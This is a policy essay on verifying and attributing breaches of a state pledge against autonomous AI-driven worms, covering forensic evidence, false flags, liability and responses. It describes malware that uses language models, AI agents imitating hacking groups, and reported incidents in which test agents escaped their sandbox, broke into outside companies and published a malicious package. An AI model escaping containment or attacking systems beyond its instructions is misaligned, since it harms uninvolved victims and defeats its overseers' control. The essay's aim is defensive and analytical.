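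These rules would be a useful start for a pledge on worms, but they have gaps. Written approval before an operation does not ensure human direction after release, and the public text does not mention self-spreading tools. Its examples of mistakes a company must report all involve Americans or computers in the United States, although most victims of a runaway worm might be elsewhere. A $1 million bond is small compared with the $670 million that NotPetya cost Merck alone. The programme also assumes a foreign group is not controlled by a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so a company might attack another state's hackers by mistake.

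The state should also say in advance what it will do if one of its worms escapes. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, recommends that governments decide beforehand when a company that hosts an AI agent may suspend it or cut off its access. This would help if the malware ran on a company's servers, but not if a worm ran on its victims' own computers, so the state would have to promise more. It could promise to warn other countries, perhaps through a channel like the one the United States and China have agreed on, and to publish what defenders need to detect and remove the worm.

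To keep that promise, the state would have to admit what it had done and might give away exploits it still wanted to use. It would also need good records. Baldoni points out that investigators have to find out whether someone ordered an AI agent to cause harm or whether it malfunctioned, acted unexpectedly or was hijacked. Agents like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE report back as little as possible and then erase themselves, so even their own operators might be unable to tell.

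## Could outsiders tell afterwards that the pledge had been broken?

Outsiders could learn little by inspecting a state's worms before it used them. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but an agency can keep a worm on a pocket-sized drive, and no inspector can prove that there are no hidden copies. The agency would also have a good reason to refuse inspection. If foreign inspectors saw which flaws a worm used, their governments could have those flaws repaired, and the weapon would lose much of its value. Even a complete inspection could not show whether the state was keeping its pledge, because the pledge restricts only how a state uses such weapons.

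Other states would therefore have to rely on what a worm left behind after its release. They would need to show that one worm spread by itself, chose its targets, adapted its attacks and had no human direction. Matsuoka warns that proving each of these points from separate incidents does not prove that any single attack included them all.

### What investigators can collect

| Evidence | What it may reveal | Why it may be missing |
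|---|---|---|
| Samples (copies of the malware's files) | Exploits, code for spreading, target lists, instructions to an AI model | The malware may delete itself |
| Memory images (copies of a computer's working memory) | Programs that were running, and text that the malware encrypts on disk | Switching off the machine usually erases the memory |
| Network records | Which machine infected which, and traffic with operators or an AI service | Many owners keep them briefly or not at all |
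| Infection patterns across victims | The order and speed of the spread | Victims may not report infections |
| Model files | Which AI model the worm ran | Only some infected machines may hold one |
| Prompts and replies | What the attackers asked of the model, and what it proposed | The worm may not save them |

A prompt, the text that instructs an AI model, is written in ordinary language, so it can show what the attackers wanted and how much they left the model to decide. With a conventional worm, analysts have to work out the purpose from the code.

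Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested what traces remain after someone runs a model on their own computer. He examined three popular programs for running models on Windows and Linux, and recovered plain-text prompt histories, usage logs and distinctive model files. One of the programs, llama.cpp, has no standard place for its files, which makes them harder to find. Murtuza assumes that the suspect is not a highly capable state and has not encrypted the disk or shredded files. A state that wanted to hide a breach would probably encrypt the disk and shred the files.

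A single machine may also hold only a fragment of the model, as each of the 15 Android TV boxes did in Anthropic's test.

### Malware that has used a language model

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five malware families with AI features, three of which attackers had used in real operations. The best known is PROMPTSTEAL, also called LameHug, which a hacking group backed by the Russian government used against Ukraine in 2025. It sent stored prompts to an AI model and, without checking them, ran the commands the model returned. One prompt was for commands to collect information about the computer and its network, and another was for commands to copy documents from the user's folders.

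These prompts show that people decided in advance what to steal and left only the wording of the commands to the model. PROMPTSTEAL collected data and did not spread by itself, so it would not have broken the pledge.

PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program, looks closer to the banned weapon. It tried to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders, and one version was designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code every hour. But the rewriting was meant to hide the program from antivirus software, not to find new ways into machines, and Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device. An investigator who saw only an AI model and self-copying code might wrongly report that the pledge had been broken. PROMPTFLUX also saved the model's replies in a log file, a record that a more careful developer would not have kept.

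The first analyses of a piece of malware can miss important features. When ESET identified PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, public reports described how it used Gemini to keep itself running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found on closer examination that its AI module could probably do much more. The malware's makers had stored general instructions in the code but supplied the goal separately, so an investigator with a sample that lacked the goal could learn the module's capabilities but not its assigned task.

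Google also found an exploit script with textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, and concluded with high confidence that AI had helped to develop it. Such signs do little to show that the pledge was broken, because it does not cover malware that people write with AI's help. The case for a breach would be stronger if investigators found different scripts of this kind on each victim's machine, with evidence that the worm had produced them there.

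### Company reports on AI-run intrusions

AI companies can sometimes see parts of an attack that the victims cannot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

The speed of an attack is weak evidence that no human directed it. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and took login tokens belonging to more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Victims who saw only the speed might have concluded that nobody was in charge.

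A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to modify and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. Victims attacked at different times could therefore have received different versions, even though the malware had not changed itself on their machines. To prove that malware had adapted itself, investigators would need to show where the changes were made.

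These reports are useful but selective. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, and outsiders cannot check the conversations behind them. A company also knows most about its own models. None of the malware or operations described above meets the whole definition of the banned weapon, but highly automated attacks are becoming more common, so investigators can infer less from automation alone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), for example, describes recent intrusions that attackers ran with frameworks for AI agents.

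### Who ran the model?

A worm that calls a commercial AI service leaves records outside its victims' networks. Akamai, an American internet security company, says a typical request includes a key identifying the account, the name of the model and the conversation so far. If every copy of a worm used the same service, the provider might have a timeline of the whole outbreak, including failed attempts. It could also see whether the same stored prompt kept arriving or somebody was sending new instructions.

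A provider's records may still point to the wrong person. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, and one criminal group in Anthropic's report used a victim's key for about three weeks. QUIETVAULT, another program on Google's list, used AI tools already installed on the infected computer, so its requests could look like the owner's. A provider may also delete its records before anyone asks for them, or refuse to give them to a foreign government.

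A state that expected an investigation would have good reason to avoid such a service and use an open-weight model. But using an open-weight model can still involve a provider. The PROMPTSTEAL malware used an open model but reached it through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's analysts were closely watching this reliance on an open model.

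The Toronto worm didn't need an AI provider, because infected machines with a suitable GPU could run its model for the others. Investigators would have to find those machines, but if one had kept the questions sent to the model and its answers, those records could show how the worm had planned attacks on many other victims. Guan and colleagues also gave the worm a memory system that preserved its discoveries between calls to the model, though a state's worm might erase such a memory as it went.

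### Evidence for the four elements

Spreading is the easiest element to establish. A sample may contain the code that copies the worm, and network records can show each new infection coming from an earlier victim. Together these are strong evidence, though operators might have started each copy by hand. It may be harder to tell whether anybody ordered the spread, since AI agents in a test have released self-replicating malware without being told to.

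One test of whether the worm chose its own targets is whether the state could have listed the machines before release. A list of addresses inside a sample of the worm suggests that people chose them. Records of the worm searching networks and attacking whatever it found suggest that the worm did. An infected computer that its owner bought and connected after the worm's release would be especially good evidence that the worm chose its own targets, because the makers could not have known about that computer. But the worm might have received an updated list after release, or deleted the original.

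To show that the worm adapted, investigators would need a record of what it tried. The best evidence would be a failed attack, the model's response to that failure, and a second attack that follows the response, which together would make a strong case. If only the successful attack survived, investigators could not easily tell whether the model had devised it or the worm had taken it from a stored set of attacks.

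**The absence of human direction** is the hardest element to prove. If a sample has no code for receiving instructions, that suggests it ran without direction, but operators could have used a separate tool. Finding such code proves little either, since operators may never have used it. PROMPTSPY, for example, had a command channel that could replace its AI account keys and a server address while it ran, but neither change would amount to choosing a target.

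### A worm on 200 machines

Suppose investigators find an AI-driven worm on 200 machines in twelve countries. The machines belong to 30 organisations. The attackers planted the worm in one of these, and it then entered the other 29. This invented example illustrates how much each kind of evidence can prove.

The investigators first line up the machines' clocks. They find that the worm usually attacked a new organisation within two minutes of discovering it, at all hours and on weekends. An officer could press a button in that time, but could hardly learn enough about the organisation to make a real decision. Human approval would be more likely if the delays had lasted hours and fallen within one country's working day, but that pattern could also arise because many office computers are switched on only during the day.

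The investigators cannot use timing to rule out that people approved a list of targets before releasing the worm. They therefore look for infected machines that joined a network after the release and for signs that the worm searched for targets, and they find both.

Next they look for control traffic. Network records survive for 120 of the 200 machines, and none shows a message from an operator. If operators had sent 29 separate approvals, each to a machine picked at random, the chance that every approval went to one of the 80 machines without records would be

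(80/200)^29 = 0.4^29 ≈ 0.000000000003.

But operators might have sent all 29 through one machine, which then passed them on in a form that the investigators did not recognise. There is a 40 percent chance that this machine's records are missing, so the lack of control traffic is weak evidence if operators did this, though it is powerful evidence otherwise. Operators can also send messages through ordinary services. PROMPTSPY's operators could restart it through Firebase Cloud Messaging, a Google service that many apps use for notifications.

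The investigators then compare attack methods and find that the worm attacked 24 machines with the same software and settings in nine different ways. A worm following one fixed rule would normally have attacked them all the same way. A conventional worm that picked stored exploits at random could also have produced this variation, so the investigators check what happened after each failure. On several machines, the next attempt corrected the specific error that had stopped the previous one. No new files had arrived from outside between attempts, so operators probably had not rebuilt the worm.

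Finally, investigators release a recovered copy of the worm in a sealed network. If it spreads for a week without help, it can operate alone. This would not prove that it did so in the real attack, but it would rule out the defence that the worm needed an operator.

With all this evidence, investigators could be confident that the worm spread and adapted by itself, and fairly confident that it chose its own targets. They would have a good case that nobody directed it, although a single hidden command channel could overturn that finding.

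### What deleting logs would remove

If the worm had deleted its logs, investigators would lose most of the failed attempts, the model's replies and the exact times of its actions on each machine. They might still know which machines it had infected and in what order, because firewalls, internet providers and central monitoring systems keep their own records, and backups may contain older copies of deleted files. A commercial AI provider's records would also survive.

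If the logs had been deleted, investigators would struggle to show that the worm had adapted, because they would see which attacks had worked but not how the worm arrived at them. They would also find it harder to tell whether people had directed the worm, since a machine that never received instructions can look the same as one that deleted them. The deletion would suggest that the attackers had something to hide, but attackers who direct an intrusion themselves often delete the logs too.

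The Toronto worm had no tools for covering its tracks, so it leaves more evidence than investigators should expect from a state's weapon.

### Which breaches would come to light?

The more machines a worm infects, the more likely somebody is to find a sample. Suppose each infected machine independently has a 1 percent chance of producing a sample that reaches researchers. With 200 infected machines, the chance of at least one sample is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. It falls to about 10 percent with ten machines and 2 percent with two. The true rate is unknown and would vary with the victims' defences, but a small operation has a much better chance of staying hidden.

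| Breach | Would anyone notice? | Could outsiders show that nobody directed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Worm destroys data in many organisations | Almost certainly | Perhaps, if enough records survive the damage |
| Worm spies on many organisations | Probably, though it may take months | The best chance, because many machines remain intact |
| Worm spies on a few organisations | Often not | Unlikely |
| Worm attacks an isolated military network | The victim might, but could keep it secret | Only if the victim released its evidence |
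| Worm fails after its second machine | Probably not | Very unlikely, because it made too few choices to study |

Visible damage also puts pressure on governments to investigate. Interface notes that officials can hardly play down an explosion or an industrial breakdown, whereas a covert intrusion is easier to ignore. But a destructive worm may wipe the disks that hold its prompts and logs. Other states could then be certain that an attack had happened but unsure whether it had broken the pledge.

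A state planning a quiet breach would therefore know that exposure was unlikely, so the pledge would do more to deter reckless releases than to deter careful spying.

### What sharing samples would add

Each country in the example would see only 16 or 17 infected machines if it worked alone. Investigators compare machines in pairs to find similar targets that the worm attacked differently. Twelve separate investigations could compare a total of 1,568 pairs, while a joint one could compare 19,900, nearly 13 times as many. Sharing evidence would also reveal the order in which the worm crossed borders, as Symantec's collection of samples did for Stuxnet.

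Researchers already search shared collections for malware that uses AI. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a year-long search for AI account keys and stored prompts in VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files. The search found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the samples were harmless programs whose makers had exposed their keys by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

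The search also uncovered MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware to use a language model. The researchers could date it because it called an OpenAI service that had closed in late 2023. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* says there was no evidence that anyone had deployed it. A shared sample can therefore show how old a program is and what it can do without showing whether anyone used it.

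The method could miss some weapons that the pledge covers. A worm that runs an open-weight model on its victims' computers needs no account key, so a search for keys would miss it. A search for prompts might still find it, unless the makers had encrypted the prompts.

Governments may also hesitate to share samples of the worm, which can contain a victim's data or a working exploit. Uploading a sample to a public service could also warn the attackers that they have been found. A closed group of national response teams could reduce these risks. It would need to exchange network records and timelines as well as samples, because investigators can seldom tell from the code alone whether a person was directing the worm. Those records can expose the layout of a victim's network, so a defence ministry might refuse to hand them over even when it wanted to prove that the pledge had been broken.

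## Could a violation be traced to a state?

Investigators who proved that a worm ran without human direction would still need to find out who released it. *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*, a Dutch government statement republished by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, divides attribution into three kinds. The table shows the evidence and proof each usually involves.

| Kind | Question | Typical evidence | Proof needed |
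|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Who probably did it, and how certain is that? | Code, servers, the order of infections | No set level, since investigators state how confident they are |
| Political | Should the government name a culprit? | Technical findings and secret intelligence | Whatever the government considers enough |
| Legal | Is a state responsible under international law? | The same, plus evidence that the attackers acted for the state | No fixed standard, but more for graver accusations and stronger responses |

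In the Dutch view, a government that accuses another state need not publish its evidence, though it may have to produce it if the dispute goes to court. Because the pledge would be a political promise, a political finding would be enough to accuse a state of breaking it. Other governments would then have to decide whether to believe an accuser that kept its best evidence secret.

### NotPetya, Stuxnet and Olympic Destroyer

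Ukraine blamed Russia soon after NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017. A comment on ICC Forum, a website for debates about international criminal law, lists the circumstantial evidence: the attack began with Ukrainian tax software on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, Russia had attacked Ukrainian networks before, and ESET linked the worm to a Russian government team. Russia denied responsibility, and its largest oil producer, Rosneft, was among the victims.

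In February 2018, less than eight months after the NotPetya attack, Britain, the United States, Denmark and several other governments publicly blamed the Russian military for it. In October 2020, more than three years after the attack, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers by name over NotPetya and other attacks. None of the six is known to have stood trial.

Stuxnet's code narrowed the list of suspects, because few governments had the money and the detailed knowledge of Natanz needed to build it. But most of what the public knows about Stuxnet came from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. The United States and Israel have never officially acknowledged the operation, which became public in 2010.

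Code can mislead investigators about who wrote it. The Olympic Destroyer malware disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on 9 February 2018. Parts of it resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, and some analysts suspected North Korea. Researchers at Kaspersky then found that a hidden record of the tools used to build the program did not match the rest of the file. Somebody had copied the record from Lazarus malware to make the group look responsible. In the charges of October 2020, American prosecutors blamed the attack on the same Russian unit they blamed for NotPetya. Russia had a motive, since a doping scandal had barred its athletes from competing under their own flag.

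The forgery failed because of one technical mistake that a more careful forger would have avoided. But even a poor false flag can be useful if it keeps other governments from agreeing on a response in the first weeks.

### Blame in public and liability in court

An official accusation did not settle who had to pay for the damage from NotPetya. The drug company Merck claimed on its property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the dispute concerned $699 million in coverage.

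The insurers' consultant, Kroll, concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack. The two sides disputed this, but the trial court did not have to settle it, because it ruled in December 2021 that the exclusion covered only traditional forms of warfare. The court noted that the insurers had not changed their wording even as cyberattacks became common. The appeal court agreed in May 2023. As PropertyCasualty360 (2023) explains, the exclusion did not apply whether the attacker was a government or a private group.

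New Jersey's highest court agreed to hear the case, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled confidentially first, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation* reports that the food company Mondelez, which had sued its insurer over a claim of more than $100 million, settled in November 2022. Neither case produced a ruling on whether Russia was responsible.

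A future insurance case might require a finding on whether a state was behind a worm. According to The Record, Lloyd's announced in 2022 that its underwriters must exclude some state-backed cyberattacks, including those that seriously impair a state's ability to function. Under such a policy, the insurer would save money by proving that a state was responsible, and the victim would lose its cover. Both would have a financial interest in the answer, so neither would be a neutral source of evidence about a broken pledge.

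### What AI takes away

Analysts often identify attackers by clues such as the code they reuse, the techniques they prefer and the servers they rent. AI makes each of these clues less reliable.

Code that a public AI model has written from scratch carries less of its human author's style, but it does carry the model's. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports up to 95.4 percent accuracy in identifying which of several models had written a program, and *Code Fingerprints* (2026) also found consistent differences among four models. But identifying an open-weight model does little to identify who used it.

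An attacker can also tell a model to imitate another attacker. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had one commercial model pose as five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. In 20 simulated attacks, the model began with the same techniques whichever group it was imitating. In the ten attacks that got further, between 55 and 80 percent of its techniques appeared in the public profile of the group it was imitating. *Synthetic APTs* concludes that anyone with access to a suitable model could now stage a false-flag attack.

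That conclusion is too strong. Real groups share many techniques, so a match of 55 percent might not fool a careful analyst. The agents did not write custom malware or cover their tracks, as the real groups do. All 20 attacks used the same attacking model, and several of the researchers work for a company that sells AI for cyber security. Still, the identical opening moves are a problem even if nobody intends to deceive, because many attackers using the same model may behave alike early on.

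Investigators have often identified attackers through their servers, because renting, paying for and logging in to a server leaves traces. A worm that needs no control server leaves none of these traces, and an AI agent that does use a control channel may leave fewer. Hugging Face, quoted in Cyber Daily, said an agent that broke into its systems in July 2026 had a control channel that ran on public services and moved itself from one to another.

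### How much certainty is lost?

A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change an investigator's mind. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the suspect did it, divided by the probability of seeing it if somebody else did. The investigator multiplies the odds held beforehand by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an investigator starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a certain state released a worm, and that half of that state's malware shows a particular coding habit, compared with 5 percent of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, so finding the habit in the worm raises the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91 percent.

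Now suppose a popular AI model writes code with the same habit, so that a third of everybody else's malware shows it too. The same evidence is then much weaker, because the ratio falls to 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5. The new odds are 1.5 to 1, and the probability is 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent.

Many states and criminals could have released the worm, so an initial suspicion of 50 percent for any one state is high. The table also shows the result for an investigator who starts at 10 percent.

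| Suspicion beforehand | After style evidence with a ratio of 10 | After style evidence with a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 60% |
| 10% | 53% | 14% |

An investigator would need six independent clues with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to learn as much as from one clue with a ratio of 10. These ratios are invented, and nobody has measured the true ones for AI-driven worms. Real clues are also seldom independent, because an attacker who fakes a state's coding style will probably fake its working hours too.

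### Evidence that survives

A person still has to choose where a worm starts, even if the worm selects every later target itself. The first victims therefore reveal more about the worm's makers than the thousands that follow. NotPetya began with users of a Ukrainian tax program, and Stuxnet's logs led back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. A state could start its worm in a misleading place, but the attack would take longer and might miss the real target.

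Motive is weaker evidence, because a target usually has several enemies with a reason to attack it. North Korea and Russia were both plausible suspects in the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. Motive can narrow the list of suspects, but it can also make a false flag more convincing.

The best evidence may come from outside the malware. A state programme has officers, budgets, test networks and orders, and foreign spies can look for all of them. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had watched Russian hackers through a security camera in the hackers' own building. In the example above, suppose intelligence of this kind has a likelihood ratio of 20. Combined with the weak style evidence, it raises even odds to 30 to 1, or a probability of 97 percent. But governments rarely publish such evidence, because doing so would reveal how they collected it.

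Attackers also make mistakes. They log in from the wrong address, reuse an old account or leave a file path with somebody's name in it. AI agents may prevent some of these errors and introduce new ones.

Researchers are also using AI to help with attribution. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, 2026) describes a program that compares new malware with samples that experts have already linked to known groups. Unlike most earlier programs, it can leave a sample unattributed. In the hardest test, 87 percent of the samples came from 60 groups that were not in its training data, and it left 94 percent of these samples unattributed. For groups in its training data, its precision was 92 percent.

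This performance is good but would not justify an accusation. Of 1,000 samples with the same mixture, 870 would come from unfamiliar groups, and the program would wrongly attribute about 52 of those to a known group. Even if it named the right group for all 130 samples from known groups, more than a quarter of its attributions to known groups would be false. It was also trained on earlier human attributions, so it would repeat their mistakes. It looks for reused code and tools, which an AI-driven worm might not contain.

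When general-purpose language models attribute malware, they often rely on indicators that the code does not support, according to *LCC-LLM* (2026). These models can help investigators decide where to look first, but people should judge who is responsible.

### "A proxy did it"

A state that investigators had identified could still deny responsibility, for example by blaming a criminal gang or patriotic hackers acting on their own.

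The general rules come from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies and of private groups acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for an act that it later adopts as its own. The Dutch statement requires "effective control" over the act itself and describes this threshold as high. Paying a group is not enough, so a government could fund hackers who released a banned worm without being legally responsible for the release.

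The pledge does not have to copy this test. A government could promise not to release such worms and also not to fund, equip or knowingly shelter anyone who does. Investigators would then need to prove support, which leaves traces such as payments and deliveries, rather than prove that an officer controlled the attack. The 2015 understanding between the United States and China on commercial hacking used similar wording, covering theft that either government knowingly supported.

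### "Somebody stole it"

This denial is sometimes true. The NSA's leaked exploits turned up in a North Korean worm and then a Russian one. An investigator who looked only at where the exploit came from would have blamed the United States for both.

A state accused of releasing an AI-driven worm could more plausibly blame someone else after the worm's first use, because a rival could recover a copy from a victim, change its starting point and release it again. That denial is much less plausible for the first outbreak, when only the worm's makers or someone who stole it from them could have had the code.

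A state's claim that its worm was stolen would deserve to be believed if it had reported the theft and warned the makers of the affected software before the attack, but not if it discovered the theft only after others had accused it. The pledge could require states to report the loss of a finished worm, although a government would be reluctant to admit that it had one.

### "It went beyond its orders"

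Two sets of incidents in 2026 made it credible to claim that software had attacked the wrong country without being instructed to, a claim that would have sounded absurd until recently.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls their actions unintended.

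Hugging Face had unusually good evidence about the attack on its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had broken in but not which model was behind it. It learned that from OpenAI, which noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. A government that secretly released a worm might never come forward.

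The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its models had entered the real systems of outside organisations, the earliest in April. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them with access. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

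The models responded differently when they found signs that their targets were real. An older one recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The newest stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. A state could therefore give an agent lawful orders and still get an unlawful attack, and two agents with the same orders might behave differently.

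The law gives a government little protection here. Under the 2001 articles, a state remains responsible when its officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An AI agent is not an official, but the officers who release it are, and their decision to release it is an act of the state. The harder question is whether a violation requires intent. Under the articles, that depends on the rule broken, so the wording of the pledge would matter a great deal.

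Nothing suggests that the US government directed OpenAI's tests, so the company's accidental break-in at Hugging Face would not count as an American act. But a foreign victim might not know that at first. Xiao (2026) warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a government could easily mistake an unintended AI cyber action for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Xiao, who works at a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes that Chinese and American agencies name emergency contact points for AI incidents. A prompt explanation through such a contact would be more believable than one after weeks of silence.

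### Should carelessness break the pledge?

A government would find it easiest to promise only that it will not *deliberately* release a banned worm. There are fair arguments for limiting the pledge in this way. Even a careful laboratory can have an accident, and calling that a broken promise treats it like an attack. A state that expects to be condemned even for an accident also has less reason to admit it and help clean the infected machines.

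A pledge that covered only intentional deployment would be nearly impossible to enforce. Outsiders seldom see the orders and conversations that would show intent, and any state that broke the pledge could say that its agent had gone further than intended. The state also controls the precautions against this, since nobody else can check its test network or respond to its alarms.

OpenAI's account of the weeks before the break-in shows how the two standards would differ:

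- On 26 May agents reached the internet against the rules, and around that time an internal team noticed.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a security test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down and added protections over the next day.
- On 7 July the tests resumed, and the next day agents reached the internet by another route.

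If a military laboratory had let a worm escape this way, a pledge that covered only intentional releases would not apply. Under a rule against negligence, other states could ask why the tests had continued after the first warnings. The laboratory could answer that it had found and repaired one problem, and that the escape resulted from a flaw nobody knew about. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

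A government would also find it hard to call such an escape unforeseeable now. Anthropic later tested two newer models in a simulation of one of its incidents. They took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, but still at rates the company called concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test may overstate what they would do on real systems. Still, a government that releases or tests such agents has been warned that instructions alone may not confine them.

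The pledge should therefore cover negligence. An escape would count as a breach unless the state could show that it had taken the precautions listed in the pledge. These might include a sealed test network, a kill switch that the worm cannot reach, and a rule that testing ends at the first sign of escape. The Dutch view of due diligence already contains a similar idea, since it holds states responsible for harmful activity on their territory that they "are, or should be, aware of".

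Putting the burden of proof on the state means other governments don't have to establish what it intended. It also gives the state a reason to keep good records. To preserve some incentive for honesty, other governments could agree to respond more mildly when a state reports a worm's escape within a few days and publishes what victims need to remove it.

### Who should make the finding?

Governments that distrust each other will not accept each other's accusations, so several proposals would have an outside body identify the state responsible. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of experts from universities and companies, with no government members. Governments disagreed in the UN talks about whether any outside body should decide who was responsible.

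Chemical weapons offer a precedent. In 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted, over Russia's objections, to let its inspectors name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The inspectors have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. However, they were acting under a treaty, and a body set up to investigate worms would not have one.

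An international cyber panel would also lack the strongest evidence. Intelligence agencies would not share their secrets with it, and a hacked company might not hand over its network records. Without this evidence, the panel could often say only that a capable group had released the worm.

A panel of independent experts could still be useful if it took on a smaller task. It could examine the samples and network records, decide whether the worm was of the banned kind, and publish how confident it was about the worm's origin. Governments would add their own intelligence and decide whom to blame. A small country without a large intelligence service would then have something to rely on besides the word of a powerful ally. The panel would need to be free to report that the evidence was inconclusive, without pressure from its funders.

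### Responses to a breach

The lawful responses open to other states depend on which kind of attribution they have achieved and on whether deploying the worm broke international law as well as the pledge.

| Response | What the responding state needs | Available if only a political pledge was broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | A political decision | Yes |
| Retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or cutting off access to servers | A political decision | Yes |
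| Sanctions, such as asset freezes and travel bans | Whatever its own law requires | Usually |
| Criminal charges against individuals | Evidence that would stand up in court | Only if the act was also a crime |
| Countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling the attacker's networks | Legal attribution and a breach of international law | No |

The Dutch statement sets strict conditions for countermeasures. The victim must call on the responsible state to answer for the breach and must normally give notice. The measures must be temporary and proportionate and may not involve force. States disagree about whether anyone other than the victim may take them.

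Releasing a worm might break international law even if the state's pledge was not legally binding. If the worm damaged foreign computers, many governments would call that a violation of sovereignty. The victim of a worm that only spied could probably respond only with accusations, expulsions and sanctions, unless the state had worded its pledge to be legally binding.

Sanctions have followed earlier attacks, but slowly. The European Union created a system of cyber sanctions in May 2019 and first used it in July 2020. The first targets included the Russian military intelligence unit behind the 2017 NotPetya attack. Asset freezes and travel bans have little effect on officers who keep no money in Europe and do not plan to visit, and Russia kept attacking Ukrainian networks.

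Compensation would matter more to bystanders than punishment. A government that trusted its own controls could promise in advance to pay for damage from any worm it made that escaped. Victims would still have to establish who made the worm, but they would not have to prove intent or negligence.
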